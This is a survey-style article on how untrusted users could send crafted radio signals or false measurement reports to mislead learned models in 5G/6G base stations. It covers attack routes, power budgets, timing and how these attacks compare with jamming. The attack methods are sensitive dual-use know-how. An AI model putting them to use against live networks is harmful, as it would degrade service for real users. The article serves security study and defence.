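# Adversarial signals from untrusted users against machine learning in wireless base stations

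## Which jobs do learned models do in a base station, and what signals do they read?

Adversarial signals against a base station are radio transmissions, or false measurement reports, that a user crafts so that a trained model in the station gives a wrong output. A base station is the fixed radio that serves the phones and other devices in one area, called a cell. Engineers have traditionally programmed it with equations for how radio waves travel and how noise behaves. *A Comprehensive Survey of Wireless Foundation Models for AI-Native 6G Networks* (Khan, Al Sbeihi and colleagues, 2026) lists least squares, minimum mean square error and maximum likelihood among these classical tools. The newer approach is to train a neural network, a function with many adjustable weights, on recorded or simulated signals until its outputs match known answers. By late 2026, some of these networks were handling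 live traffic. Their inputs arrive over the air, where anyone within range can transmit.

### One transmission, from phone to base station

Before a 5G phone sends data, it uses a low-density parity-check (LDPC) code to add redundant bits that let the receiver correct errors. The phone then groups the bits into symbols. Each symbol is a complex number whose size gives the strength of the radio wave and whose angle gives its phase, meaning how far the wave has shifted within its cycle. In QPSK, the phone chooses among four symbols, $1+j$, $1-j$, $-1+j$ and $-1-j$, so each symbol carries two bits. A denser scheme such as 16-QAM carries four bits per symbol, but its symbols are closer together, so the receiver can more easily mistake one for another.

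The phone sends these symbols side by side on many narrow frequencies, the subcarriers, commonly 15 or 30 kHz apart in 5G. This method is orthogonal frequency-division multiplexing (OFDM), and it makes the receiver's problem much simpler. On its way to the antenna the wave fades and bounces off walls and vehicles, and the delayed copies overlap. On one narrow subcarrier, all of that amounts to multiplying by a single complex number:

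$$y = hx + n$$

Here $x$ is the symbol sent, $y$ is what the station receives, $n$ is noise, and $h$ is the channel. Zheng, Xiao and colleagues (2026) write the same relation in matrix form for the downlink, from station to phone, in *AI-Native 6G Physical Layer with Cross-Module Optimization and Cooperative Control Agents*. The uplink has the same form, with the phone sending and the station receiving.

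Each pair of antenna and subcarrier has its own $h$. With 64 antennas and 600 subcarriers, one single-antenna phone has 38,400 of these complex numbers, and they change as the phone moves. Any measured or reported estimate of them is called channel state information (CSI).

To let the station measure the channel, the phone mixes in pilots, which are symbols that the receiver knows beforehand. Suppose the pilot is $1+j$ and the true channel is $0.5j$, which halves the wave's strength and turns its phase by a quarter of a cycle. Without noise the station would receive $-0.5+0.5j$. With a noise value of $0.1$ it receives $-0.4+0.5j$, and dividing by the known pilot gives the estimate

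$$\hat{h} = \frac{-0.4+0.5j}{1+j} = 0.05+0.45j$$

which is close to the truth. Now the phone sends the data symbol $1-j$. It arrives, leaving noise aside, as $0.5+0.5j$. The station divides by its estimate, a step called equalisation, and gets about $1.22-0.98j$. The nearest of the four allowed symbols is $1-j$, so both bits come out right.

The simple division above cannot distinguish noise from another transmitter's deliberate signal. Anything that arrives during the pilot enters the estimate in proportion to its strength. To spoil a QPSK bit under this method, the other transmitter would have to turn the estimate by 45 degrees, which takes at least half the pilot's received power, at the right phase. An estimator trained from data has no such simple bound.

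Real receivers refine both steps. Pilots occupy only some of the subcarriers and moments, so the station has to estimate the channel between them. Zheng and colleagues equalise with a linear minimum mean square error filter, which for a single antenna is $\hat{x} = h^{*}y/(|h|^2+\sigma^2)$, where $h^{*}$ is the complex conjugate of the channel and $\sigma^2$ is the noise power. This is nearly the same as dividing by the channel when the channel is strong, and the $\sigma^2$ term stops the filter from amplifying noise when it is weak. The receiver then computes a log-likelihood ratio for every bit, whose sign gives the more likely value and whose size gives the confidence. The LDPC decoder combines these ratios with the redundant bits to recover the message, and a wrong bit with high confidence harms decoding more than an uncertain one.

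The station also needs to know the channel when it transmits to the phone. A station with many antennas (massive MIMO) can weight the signal at each antenna so that the copies arrive in step at one phone and largely cancel at others, which is called beamforming or precoding. How the station learns the downlink channel depends on how the operator divides the band. In time-division duplexing (TDD), both directions use the same frequency at different times. The channel between two antennas is then the same both ways (reciprocity), so the station can reuse what it measured from the phone's pilots. In frequency-division duplexing (FDD), the directions use different frequencies, so the station cannot rely on that measurement. The phone has to measure pilots from the station and report back. In conventional 5G, it reports by choosing an entry from a predefined codebook of antenna weights.

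The last job is resource control, which includes scheduling and link adaptation. A scheduler decides which phone gets which subcarriers and when, and link adaptation sets how many bits each symbol carries and how much redundancy is added. Zheng and colleagues describe the conventional method of link adaptation as a lookup table that maps the channel quality index reported by the phone to a modulation and coding scheme. Blocks of data are lost if the chosen rate is too high for the channel, and spectrum is wasted if it is too low.

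### Where neural networks replace or assist a step

The 3rd Generation Partnership Project (3GPP) develops the 4G and 5G standards and publishes them in numbered releases. Only some learned functions depend on those standards.

| Job | Where the model runs | What goes in | What comes out | Standing in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Channel estimation | Base station | Received pilots | Channel per subcarrier and antenna | Research |
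| Neural receiver | Base station | Received pilots and data symbols | Confidence for each bit | Research |
| CSI compression | Encoder in the device, decoder in the base station | The device's downlink measurement, then a short report | Rebuilt CSI or antenna weights | Specification work in Release 20 |
| CSI prediction | Device | Past downlink measurements | Forecast of the channel | In Release 19 |
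| Beam prediction | Device or base station | Signal strength on a few beams | Best beams from a larger set | In Release 19 |
| Positioning | Device, base station or location server | Timing, power and phase of received pilots | Coordinates, or an intermediate measurement | In Release 19 |
| Link adaptation and scheduling | Base station | Indicators of radio conditions | Bits per symbol, redundancy, allocation | Live networks |
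| Network-level control | Base station or separate controller | Measurements from cells and devices | Power, load and handover settings | Supported in the standards, roll-outs under way |
| Signal classification | Any receiver | Raw samples | Type of signal | Research |

A neural receiver estimates the channel, equalises the signal and computes bit confidences in one network. It takes in the whole received grid of pilots and data, and its output goes to an ordinary LDPC decoder. Lin (2026), in *Toward AI-Native 6G Air Interface*, discusses how a neural receiver may let the transmitter send fewer pilots, which leaves more room for data. With fewer pilots, the receiver also has fewer known symbols to use for checks.

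Some researchers have trained the transmitter and the receiver together. *Deep Learning for Wireless Communications* (Erpek, O'Shea and colleagues, 2020) describes such a pair running over the air on off-the-shelf software-defined radios, which process signals in ordinary computer code. The experimenters trained the pair on a simulated channel, then fine-tuned the receiver on the real one, and the pair came within about 1 dB of a conventional scheme. This was a laboratory demonstration, and 5G phones do not work this way.

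CSI compression reduces the overhead of FDD reports. According to 3GPP's working draft *TR 38.843 V1.2.0* (2023), a full-precision description of the target CSI can take up to about 150,000 bits, while a report should stay within about 1,000. An encoder network in the phone compresses the description, and a decoder network in the base station expands it again. 3GPP calls this a two-sided model. The decoder has a few milliseconds to process a message generated by the phone. Based on simulations, Zheng and colleagues propose a decoder that outputs the antenna weights directly instead of rebuilding the channel first, so an error in the report becomes an error in the beam with no step in between.

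CSI prediction compensates for the delay between measuring the channel and using the report, during which the phone may move. A neural network in the phone extrapolates from recent measurements, and the phone reports the predicted channel instead of the measured one.

At high frequencies the station sends narrow beams, and trying them all to find the right one for each phone takes time. With beam prediction, the phone measures a small set of beams and a model infers the best beam in a larger set, either for the same moment or for a little later. This also shortens the phone's report. In the 3GPP draft, a report uses 7 bits for the strongest beam and 4 for each of the others, so reporting 16 beams takes 67 bits and reporting 128 would take 515. If the model runs in the network, its input comes from the phone.

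For positioning, 3GPP distinguishes direct methods, in which the model outputs the location, from assisted methods, in which it improves an intermediate estimate, such as the signal's arrival time or whether the path is a clear line of sight. One of the five arrangements in the 3GPP study places an assisting model in the base station, where it takes the station's own measurement of the received signal as input.

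Signal classification is not part of the link between phone and base station, but it appears repeatedly in research on attacks because radios that share spectrum must identify other transmitters. A neural network takes in raw samples of the wave, each a pair of numbers, and identifies the modulation. Erpek and colleagues report a comparison in which a convolutional network, a type also common in image recognition, was considerably more accurate than two older machine-learning methods across a range of signal strengths.

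Users can influence these models in two ways. Channel estimators, neural receivers, base-station positioning models and signal classifiers use a waveform that the station's antennas receive, which a stranger's transmission can disturb. CSI decoders and network-side beam prediction models use numbers that a device measures and sends. The station cannot observe these measurements directly, and a dishonest device can send false numbers.

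### Standards, live networks and research

3GPP first examined learned models on the radio link itself in TR 38.843. It chose CSI feedback, beam management and positioning as use cases, but noted that this choice implied nothing about later standards. The report belongs to Release 18 and has been under change control since December 2023, according to its official 3GPP record, *Study on Artificial Intelligence (AI)/Machine Learning (ML) for NR air interface*. Release 19 then turned selected results into binding specifications and added rules for collecting data and monitoring performance, according to *AI/ML Life Cycle Management for Interoperable AI Native RAN* (2025).

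According to *Industrial Viewpoints on RAN Technologies for 6G* (2025), companies extensively evaluated learned models for beam management and positioning in Release 18 and found tangible benefits. CSI prediction had not yet been thoroughly compared with classical methods, and it entered Release 19 only after further study. Gao, Wu and colleagues (2026) report in *AI/ML for Mobile Networks* that Release 19 left CSI compression open. *A Tale of Two Mobile Generations* (2025) describes the work remaining for Release 20: a handshake by which the phone and base station agree on matching halves of the model, and ways for rival vendors to train those halves.

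3GPP's *38.300 v19.3.0* specifies where models may run. For beam management, it supports models on both the network side and the device side. For CSI prediction, it supports them only on the device side, so the base station receives the output of a model that someone else built and runs. For assisted positioning with a model in the base station, the station both trains and runs the model. The specification also covers slower decisions that span many cells, such as energy saving, load balancing, mobility and network slicing (dividing one network into several virtual ones). According to Critical Comms' *3GPP freezes Release 19 and progress begins on 6G*, the first binding 6G standards should come in Release 21.

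The standard specifies the signals and reports that pass between a base station and a phone, but leaves the algorithms to the manufacturer. Lin points out that a base station may use learning to schedule traffic, or a phone may use a neural receiver, without the other side knowing or needing to know. The standard therefore doesn't show which learned functions a given station runs. It may include a function that is hardly used and omit one that is widely used.

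Link adaptation belongs to the second group and has the clearest record on live traffic. On 12 May, Ericsson (2026) announced that it and T-Mobile had moved a learned scheduler with link adaptation into large commercial trials in the United States. A neural network in the base station's own hardware predicts fast-changing radio conditions. Ericsson's headline figure was a gain of up to 15 percent. TelecomTV's *T-Mobile 5G-Advanced network achieves world first with Ericsson AI-RAN innovation* gives a more specific figure, close to 10 percent more data per unit of spectrum. In March, AT&T (2026) described a demonstration of similar Ericsson software on Intel processors, and Ericsson reported up to 20 percent more throughput in those tests than with rule-based link adaptation.

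By autumn, more operators were reporting results. AT&T and Verizon described measurable gains in throughput, spectral efficiency and coverage (Tomás 2026, *AI in the RAN moves toward the scale test*). Verizon has also agreed to roll out Ericsson's controller platform nationally, with first deployments due before the end of 2026 (Telecompaper, *Verizon commences roll-out of AI RAN optimisations through Ericsson Intelligent Controller*). The platform hosts rApps, slow control applications that plug into the radio network through open interfaces. In Australia, Optus found gains on its live network in link adaptation and in predicting and compensating for coverage, while SK Telecom warned that such features are hard to scale across equipment from several vendors (Blackman 2026, *AI-RAN gets real*). Ericsson alone had about 15 customers in live deployments or trials by September (Tomás 2026, *Ericsson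 says telco-grade AI RAN must deliver measurable gains at scale*).

These features are already running, but how much they help is harder to say because the figures come from companies that sell or operate the equipment, many are best cases, and they mix different measures. IEEE ComSoc's *Ericsson’s Modest 5G Traffic Forecast Miss* reports that Ericsson's technology chief estimated that about 60,000 network nodes run its AI features and spoke of gains of 20 to 25 percent, while the trade publication Light Reading put the gain from learned link adaptation at around 10 percent. For security, the number of nodes matters more than the size of the gains because it means that learned models already act on radio conditions at a large scale.

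The functions that attack researchers have studied most, such as neural receivers and CSI decoders, are still mostly in simulation. Even there, with no attacker, they can fail when conditions differ from those in training. Gao and colleagues trained CSI-feedback models on channels from one simulator and tested them on channels from another. One simulator traces individual rays through a modelled scene, and the other draws channels from statistical rules. Without retraining, the models failed on the other simulator's channels. Fine-tuning on those channels recovered most of the lost performance, and compact attention-based networks coped better than older designs. Gao and colleagues add that most published studies use a single dataset for training and testing, so the problem doesn't appear in their results. Khan and colleagues describe the same weakness when antennas, hardware or users' speeds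 change.

### Adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input with a small change that somebody computed in order to make a trained model go wrong. Let $f$ be the model, $r$ its input (received pilots, say) and $t$ the correct output. The loss $L$ is a number that measures how far the model's output is from the correct one. The attacker looks for a perturbation $\delta$ that solves

$$\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon}\; L\big(f(r+\delta),\,t\big)$$

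The attacker searches all changes $\delta$ no larger than $\varepsilon$ for the one that makes the output most wrong. Training, by contrast, holds the examples fixed and adjusts the weights to make the loss small. In radio, the natural measure of size is energy, because the squared length of $\delta$ is the energy of the added signal. To get one particular wrong answer, such as a chosen beam, the attacker instead minimises the loss measured against that answer.

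The usual way to solve the problem is projected gradient descent (PGD). The attacker starts from a zero or random perturbation and computes the gradient, which is how fast the loss would rise with a slight increase in each input number. The attacker then takes a small step in that direction, which makes the output a little worse. If the perturbation now exceeds the limit, the attacker projects it, meaning shrinks it back to the allowed size. The attacker repeats these steps, often tens of times. (The method is called "descent" because raising the loss is the same as descending on its negative.) PGD finds a strong perturbation but not necessarily the strongest, so a model that withstands it may still fail under a better search.

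A computed signal can change a model's output far more than random noise of the same power. In a simplified case, a model multiplies each of 1,000 inputs by a weight and adds up the results. Random noise raises some terms and lowers others, so most of its effect cancels. A perturbation proportional to the weights pushes every term in the same direction. For equal energy, it moves the total about 32 times as far (the square root of 1,000), so noise would need roughly 1,000 times the power, or 30 dB more, to match it. Neural networks are not linear, so the factor will differ from model to model. The calculation also assumes that the attacker knows the weights and can set each input exactly as the station receives it, but the attacker's signal passes through a radio channel that changes it on the way.

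## What can an untrusted user do to those signals, and why not simply jam them?

An attacker's transmission reaches the base station through a channel of its own, so on one subcarrier the station receives

$$y = hx + gz + n$$

Here $hx$ is the honest user's symbol after its channel, $z$ is what the attacker sends, and $g$ is the channel from the attacker to the station. The perturbation that enters the model is $\delta = gz$. An attacker who wants a particular $\delta$ must know $g$ and compensate for it, and must transmit at the right time on the right subcarriers. *Exploring Practical Vulnerabilities of Machine Learning-based Wireless Systems* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2023) identifies these two difficulties, the attacker's channel and the lack of synchronisation, as specific to radio.

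### Three routes to the model's input

In uplink injection, the attacker transmits at the same time and on the same subcarriers as another user's phone. The two waves add up at the station's antennas, and a channel estimator or neural receiver takes in the sum. Saini, Mohammadi and Gerstacker simulated this in *On the Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Receivers with Unrolled LDPC Decoders* (2026) for a station with two antennas, 14 OFDM symbols and 128 subcarriers. Their attacker sets all 3,584 received numbers freely. A real attacker with one antenna would choose only 1,792 values, one per symbol and subcarrier, and the channels would fix how each value arrives at the two receiving antennas. Against a station with 64 antennas, the attacker would choose one number for every 64 received. Saini and colleagues leave out the attacker's channel, so they present their results as a weakness of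 the receiver model rather than an attack someone could carry out over the air.

An older form of uplink injection works against stations that use ordinary equations as well as those that use neural networks. If the attacker sends the same pilot $p$ as the victim, the station receives $(h+g)p$ and estimates the victim's channel as $h+g$ instead of $h$. In a TDD network, the station then aims the victim's downlink beam partly at the attacker. *Pilot Spoofing Attack on the Downlink of Cell-Free Massive MIMO* (2024) describes the result as severe information leakage.

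In FDD, an attacker can mislead the station through downlink pilot injection, which means transmitting during the station's pilots so that the phone measures and reports the wrong channel. Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) simulated the whole chain, from the attacker's antennas through the phone's estimator and encoder to the base station's decoder, in *Adversarial Pilot Injection Against AI-Based CSI Feedback in FDD Massive MIMO Systems*. They assumed that error checks and retransmissions deliver every reported bit correctly. The station still reconstructs the wrong channel because the phone's measurement was wrong before it formed the report.

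In false reporting, the attacker controls a device that the network serves and uses it to send made-up measurements, or to distort its own pilots so that the station measures a channel that does not exist. This idea is older than learned models too. *Poisoned Feedback* (2010), by its authors' account the first study of malicious channel reports in multi-antenna systems, considered a user whose only aim was to worsen a multicast service for the other receivers.

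Other users misreport their channels for their own gain. According to *Impact of Channel State Misreporting on Multi-user Massive MIMO Scheduling Performance* (2018), a user who overstates its channel quality can win extra spectrum from schedulers that favour good channels, but not from round-robin schedulers, which serve users in turn regardless of quality. This holds when each block of spectrum goes to a single user. The effects are more complicated when several users share a block and its power. The same paper recounts an attack in which a user sends false reports about a channel's direction to eavesdrop on a signal meant for someone else.

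### Why SIM cards and encryption do not close these routes

The SIM card holds a secret key. When a phone connects, the phone and the network use that key to prove their identities to each other and to derive further keys. Some of these keys encrypt messages, and others provide integrity protection by producing a short code for each message, which the receiver recomputes to check that nobody has altered the message.

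5G applies both in the packet data convergence protocol (PDCP), an upper layer of the radio link. 3GPP's *6.5 RRC security mechanisms* states that "no layers below PDCP shall be integrity protected". Pilots, CSI reports and scheduling commands belong to those lower layers. According to Nokia's *Reinforced access stratum security for 6G*, cryptography there would have to meet strict real-time deadlines, and the designers of 4G expected attacks on those layers to be difficult and to do limited harm. 5G kept the arrangement. *Breaking 5G on The Lower Layer* (2026) also attributes the lack of protection to latency. The lower layers attach a checksum to each block of data, but computing it requires no secret key, so it catches accidental errors but not forgeries.

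Nokia proposes extending encryption and integrity checks to short control messages in 6G, which would make them much harder for outsiders to forge. This would not protect pilots, which carry no message to check, so an attacker's signal could still enter the channel estimate.

Cryptography also does not stop a registered user from misbehaving, because authentication establishes whose subscription a device is using, not whether the device follows the rules. Ganiuly, Bolatbek and Smaiyl (2025), in *Cross-Layer Detection of Wireless Misbehavior Using 5G RAN Telemetry and Operational Metadata*, demonstrated this on an indoor 5G testbed. Their modified device kept a valid connection and left all its protected signalling intact, but it transmitted above its proper power, let its timing drift, and sent short bursts on frequencies that the station had not assigned to it. With 4 dB of extra power,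 the station's median measurement of the device's signal quality rose by about 3.7 dB. Any model that uses this measurement would have received the inflated value.

### Arriving at the right moment

The station tells each phone when and on which subcarriers to transmit, using a downlink control channel that anyone in range can receive. According to *Towards Resilient 5G* (2019), 5G leaves this channel unencrypted, as 4G did.

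Two studies from 2026 used scheduling information in working radio systems. In *When the UE Turns Adversary*, Alaimo, Dino and colleagues (2026) considered a compromised phone that shares its own transmission schedule so that a nearby jammer can place noise on exactly the frequencies the phone uses. They built the attack in a laboratory, with the devices 50 to 150 cm apart.

In *5Gone*, Erni, Kotuliak and colleagues (2026) instead got the schedule by listening to the station's messages to all connecting phones. They used it for uplink overshadowing, in which the attacker sends a complete message in the victim's slot at slightly higher power and the station decodes the stronger signal. They targeted the messages that set up a connection, which are sent before encryption starts. Some networks require a phone to answer within 500 microseconds, and the attack system met that deadline. In one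 laboratory run, a phone tried to connect 1,151 times and the attack failed once. The researchers also tested some attacks on a live network with the operator's permission, targeting their own phones from a favourable position.

An attacker also has to allow for its distance from the station. Phones far from the station transmit earlier than those nearby, so that all their signals arrive together. This lead is called the timing advance. *AdaptOver* (2021), an overshadowing study on 4G, reports a rural test with a timing advance of about 26 microseconds, or some 3.9 km between attacker and station. The attacker transmitted at 14.2 dBm (26 milliwatts) per antenna port, before antenna gain. In a city, where most attack positions had no line of sight, the attackers used up to 28.5 dBm, about 0.7 watts.

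Overshadowing shows that an outsider can transmit in another user's slot, but a crafted perturbation usually needs finer control. An overshadowing message brings its own pilots, so the station measures the attacker's channel and corrects for it. The station makes no such correction for a perturbation, which has to combine with the victim's wave in the right phase. At 3.5 GHz the wavelength is 8.6 cm, so if the attacker's path grows by 4.3 cm, half a wavelength, the perturbation reverses sign. A timing error of 100 nanoseconds is harmless to an ordinary phone, but it also turns the perturbation's phase by 138 degrees between the two ends of a block of 128 subcarriers spaced 30 kHz apart. Some attackers avoid the problem by designing a perturbation that works across many phases, though this usually takes more power.

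### What the attacker knows and owns

A white-box attacker knows the model's structure and weights. An attacker is unlikely to know these for a commercial base station, although an insider or a leak could reveal them. A black-box attacker lacks this knowledge but can train a surrogate, a substitute model for the same task, and use it to compute the perturbation. Perturbations often carry over from one model to another, and *Causal AI-Driven Secure mmWave Beam Alignment with Defensive Variational Autoencoders* (2026) bases its black-box attack on this.

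Training data therefore matter almost as much to an attacker as the weights. An attacker with the manufacturer's data, or the same simulator, can build a closer surrogate. One who has to collect signals off the air is at a disadvantage. Adesina, Hsieh and colleagues (2020) point out in *Adversarial Machine Learning in Wireless Communications using RF Data* that such data reach the attacker through a different channel and are imperfect from the start.

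Studies also differ in what they assume the attacker knows about the signals. At one extreme, Saini and colleagues compute each perturbation for the exact channel, noise and coded message it will encounter. They also test perturbations on channels they were not designed for, which is closer to what an outsider could do. Zhai and colleagues assume that the attacker knows the neural networks and the pilots, but only average properties of its own channel, such as its strength and the direction of its direct path. The attacker never sees the victim's current channel. Both studies assume that the attacker's signal arrives synchronized with the legitimate one.

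The attacker's own channel to the station is easier to learn than the victim's. In TDD, the attacker can listen to the station's pilots and rely on reciprocity. The victim's channel depends on the victim's location, and an eavesdropper elsewhere receives the victim's signal through a different channel.

An attacker's equipment also limits how precisely it can aim a perturbation and how much power it can transmit. With several antennas, an attacker can aim at a chosen receiver, but even the well-informed, synchronised attackers modelled in *Intelligent Disruption* (2026) each leak some interference to other receivers.

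### How distance and power set the ratio at the station

The perturbation-to-signal ratio (PSR) is the attack's power divided by the legitimate signal's power, in decibels. A factor of 10 is 10 dB, and a factor of 2 is about 3 dB. A link budget shows which PSR an attacker can reach. It adds the gains and subtracts the losses between transmitter and receiver:

$$P_{\text{received}} = P_{\text{sent}} + G - L(d)$$

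Powers are in dBm, decibels relative to one milliwatt. $G$ is the gain of the station's antenna, and $L(d)$ is the loss over a distance of $d$ metres. For this example, take a frequency of 3.5 GHz, a gain of 15 dB and the loss

$$L(d) = 43.3 + 35\log_{10} d$$

The 43.3 dB is the loss over the first metre in free space. The factor of 35 is an assumption meant to resemble a built-up area. In free space it would be 20.

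Suppose the honest phone transmits 23 dBm (0.2 watts) from 200 m away. This is close to a phone's usual maximum. EventHelix's *PDCP NR sequence numbers* shows a captured report from a phone with a limit between 22 and 23 dBm. The path loses 123.9 dB, and the signal arrives at −85.9 dBm. An attacker with an identical phone at 400 m loses 134.4 dB and arrives at −96.4 dBm. The PSR at the station is therefore −10.5 dB, meaning the attacker's received power is about 9 percent of the user's. If the user occupies 5 MHz, a typical receiver's own noise over that bandwidth is around −102 dBm, so the attack is nearly 6 dB above the noise.

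The antenna gain and the first-metre loss are the same for both transmitters, so they cancel:

$$\text{PSR} = P_a - P_u - 35\log_{10}\frac{d_a}{d_u}$$

where $a$ stands for the attacker and $u$ for the user. With the user still at 200 m and 23 dBm, the formula gives these values at the station:

| Attacker's power | 100 m | 200 m | 400 m | 800 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 W (a phone) | +10.5 dB | 0 dB | −10.5 dB | −21.1 dB |
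| 1 W | +17.5 dB | +7.0 dB | −3.5 dB | −14.1 dB |
| 10 W | +27.5 dB | +17.0 dB | +6.5 dB | −4.1 dB |

The two higher powers match those of jammers on the market. *Jamming attacks in 5G wireless networks* (Forssell, Björkegren and colleagues, 2026) gives the power of a typical battery-powered handheld jammer as 1 watt per band, and that of externally powered ones as 10 watts or more.

Real conditions can change these figures considerably. Stations order nearby phones to reduce their power, but an attacker can ignore such orders. If the honest phone sent only 10 dBm, every entry would rise by 13 dB, and the signal from an attacker's ordinary phone at 400 m would arrive stronger than the user's. The table also assumes that all the attacker's power falls on the user's 5 MHz. If the attacker spread it evenly over a 100 MHz band, only a twentieth would fall there, and every entry would drop by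 13 dB. Buildings can also block the attacker's or the user's signal.

The ratio also depends on where a study measures it. Saini and colleagues set it at the receiver, and Zhai and colleagues set it at the transmitter by comparing the total energy that the attacker and the station send during the pilots. In the first case worked out above, the two phones transmit at equal power, so the PSR is 0 dB at the transmitters and −10.5 dB at the station.

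In downlink pilot injection, the attacker competes with a base station's transmit power rather than a phone's. One setting in the simulations by Zhai and colleagues is a transmitter-side PSR of −4 dB, which means the attacker transmits 40 percent as much energy as the station. That would take 2.4 watts against a 6-watt cell and 16 watts against a 40-watt cell. An attacker close to the phone could produce the same interference with much less, because the effect depends on the power that reaches the phone.

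### Noise of equal power as the baseline

Any unwanted signal harms reception if it is strong enough. To test whether a model has a weakness of its own, researchers therefore have to compare the crafted signal with random noise of the same received power, on the same subcarriers and at the same times. Otherwise they may blame the signal's design for damage that its power alone would have caused.

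Simulations have produced both outcomes. Saini and colleagues found that a standard attack on a neural receiver barely beat such noise until they changed what the attack optimised. But pilots crafted by Zhai and colleagues did far more damage than noise with the same energy.

The comparison is most informative about real attacks when it holds the damage fixed and measures how much more power the noise needs. If the noise needs 10 dB more, the crafted signal causes the same damage with a tenth of the power. Under the path-loss formula above, its sender could instead use as much power as the noise jammer and transmit from about 1.9 times as far away. An advantage of 1 dB would extend the distance by only 7 percent, which is hardly worth the effort of learning the model and the channels.

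### How crafted signals compare with jamming

Someone who only wants to cut off service has little reason to craft an adversarial signal. Forssell and colleagues describe jammers as cheap and easy to obtain, though most countries prohibit them. Burglars use them to stop victims from calling for help, and thieves use them to disable a stolen vehicle's tracker. None of them needs to know which receiver the station runs, because noise on the pilots corrupts channel estimates and beams whether the station computes them with a neural network or an equation.

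5G can resist jamming because it spreads coded data over many subcarriers and can switch to slow, very robust transmission. Forssell and colleagues note that low-rate links can survive when noise and interference together exceed the signal by well over 6 dB, a factor of four in power. Blocking such a link takes a strong signal, which is easy to notice. In a recording from one of Ericsson's radios, a jammer that swept across the band caused a clear jump in received power.

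Selective jamming saves power by covering only the victim's resources. An uplink allocation of 52 resource blocks, each with 12 subcarriers 15 kHz apart, occupies 9.36 MHz. Jamming only that part of a 100 MHz band takes about a tenth of the power needed to jam the whole band. This saving comes from knowing the schedule and doesn't depend on a weakness in a model, so studies should not count it as an effect of crafting the signal.

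| Attack | Usual aim | Power at the receiver | What the attacker needs | Visible effects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wideband jamming | Block service for everyone nearby | High over the whole band | A jammer | A jump in received power |
| Selective jamming | Block one user or one type of signal | High on a few subcarriers | Schedule and timing | Repeated transmission failures |
| Overshadowing | Replace a chosen message | Slightly above the victim's | Schedule, timing and protocol knowledge | Unusual connection failures |
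| Crafted perturbation | Make a model give a wrong output | Often below the legitimate signal's, in simulations | Timing, and some knowledge of the model and channels | Possibly only poorer service |
| False reporting | Gain resources or harm others | No extra power | A connected device under the attacker's control | Reports that disagree with other measurements |

Crafted signals and false reports make more sense than jamming for an attacker who wants a particular wrong decision, or wants the damage to continue unnoticed. A cell that goes silent prompts an investigation, while a user who keeps getting a poor beam may just seem to have poor reception. *When Wireless Security Meets Machine Learning* (Sagduyu, Shi and colleagues, 2020) emphasised the small footprint and energy efficiency of attacks on learned radio systems. But a lower-power attack may still be detectable, since a station can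 examine more than total power.

### Evidence from outside the laboratory

Jamming is already a practical problem. Forssell and colleagues cite Finland's transport and communications agency, which found 714 personal satellite navigation jammers on the country's roads in 2023.

None of the works named here documents the use of a crafted signal against a base station's learned model outside simulations, laboratories and authorised tests. The live trial by Erni and colleagues comes closest in its radio technique, but it replaced connection messages rather than attacking a model. Nokia considers the wider lack of protection in the lower layers "probably not yet actively exploited" in 4G and 5G. MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation, keeps a public catalogue of attack techniques against 5G, in which it labels only a minority as observed and the rest as theoretical or proof of concept.

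The lack of known cases is weak evidence of safety, because learned functions have only recently begun to handle live traffic, and an operator who sees a slow connection would consider many ordinary explanations before suspecting a crafted signal.

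## How do these attacks differ from attacks on image and speech models?

In the simplest attack on an image model, the attacker slightly changes the pixel values in an image file and submits it, so the model receives exactly the values the attacker chose. A radio attacker cannot edit the base station's input and can only add to it by transmitting a signal from a distance.

For a station with several antennas, the earlier equation for the received signal becomes

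$$\mathbf{y}_k = \mathbf{h}_k x_k + \mathbf{g}_k z_k + \mathbf{n}_k$$

Here $k$ stands for one subcarrier at one moment, and each bold letter is a list with one complex number per antenna. As before, $x$ comes from the user and $z$ from the attacker. The station also applies preprocessing $P$ to the signal before passing it to the model $f$, so the output is $f(P(\mathbf{y}))$. In an image attack, the output is just $f(x+\delta)$, where $x$ is the image and the attacker sets every number in $\delta$.

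### What the attacker loses

An attacker computes the most damaging perturbation from the gradient at the input it is added to, so the best perturbation differs from input to input. Someone attacking an image model has the image, but a radio attacker may know the pilots, which are public, and not the user's data, the user's channel or the noise, which arises largely inside the station's own receiver. Listening first helps little, because the attacker would have to receive an OFDM symbol, compute a perturbation and transmit it before the symbol ended. With subcarriers 30 kHz apart, a symbol lasts about 33 microseconds. Attackers therefore often prepare a universal perturbation, a single signal meant to work on many inputs.

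Trial and error is also harder for a radio attacker. Many image and language models answer queries through a public interface, so an attacker can submit variations and keep what works. Adesina and colleagues point out that a radio attacker cannot query its target this way and has to watch how the radios behave. For example, an attacker who sees a request to resend a block learns that decoding failed, but not how close the previous attempts came.

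The attacker's oscillator also runs at a slightly different frequency from the user's. A difference of one part in ten million would be 350 Hz at 3.5 GHz, enough to rotate the perturbation's phase by 63 degrees over a half-millisecond slot. An attacker can tune its oscillator to the station's signal, as phones do, but some error remains. Errors in arrival time add a further rotation that grows from one subcarrier to the next.

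When the receiver has several antennas, an attacker with one antenna has much less freedom. With two receiving antennas and an attacker's channel $\mathbf{g} = (1, j)$, whatever the attacker sends arrives equally strong at both antennas and a quarter of a cycle ahead at the second. If the model is most sensitive to a wave that arrives a quarter of a cycle *behind* at the second antenna, the attacker cannot produce any part of that wave. With 64 antennas, if the most harmful direction is unrelated to the attacker's channel, on average only 1/64 of the perturbation's energy falls along it. For a model that behaves linearly over small changes, the attacker would need 64 times the received power, or 18 dB more, to match someone who could set the perturbation at each antenna independently. More attacking antennas would recover some of this loss.

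Preprocessing changes the perturbation again. The receiver adjusts its overall gain, aligns the signal in time and often equalises it. With one antenna and an accurate channel estimate, equalisation turns the received signal into

$$\frac{y}{h} = x + \frac{g}{h}z + \frac{n}{h}$$

An attacker who wants to control what reaches a model behind the equaliser must know $g/h$, which includes the victim's channel as well as the attacker's own. The form of the input also matters. Adesina and colleagues cite evidence that perturbations designed for models trained on time-domain samples do not necessarily work on models trained on frequency features.

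Gopalakrishnan and Hailes (2025), in *Towards Trustworthy Wi-Fi CSI-based Sensing*, tested how much physical limits weaken an attack. They attacked five types of neural network that recognise a person's activity from the way movement changes a Wi-Fi channel. At first their white-box attack could change each channel measurement freely. Then they required the perturbation to vary smoothly over frequency and time, to follow the correlation between receiving antennas, and to stay statistically close to ordinary measurements. The average success rate fell from 53.5 to 27.1 percent on one dataset and from 75.4 to 19.3 percent on another. The second dataset has only one antenna channel, so the other limits must account for its entire drop.

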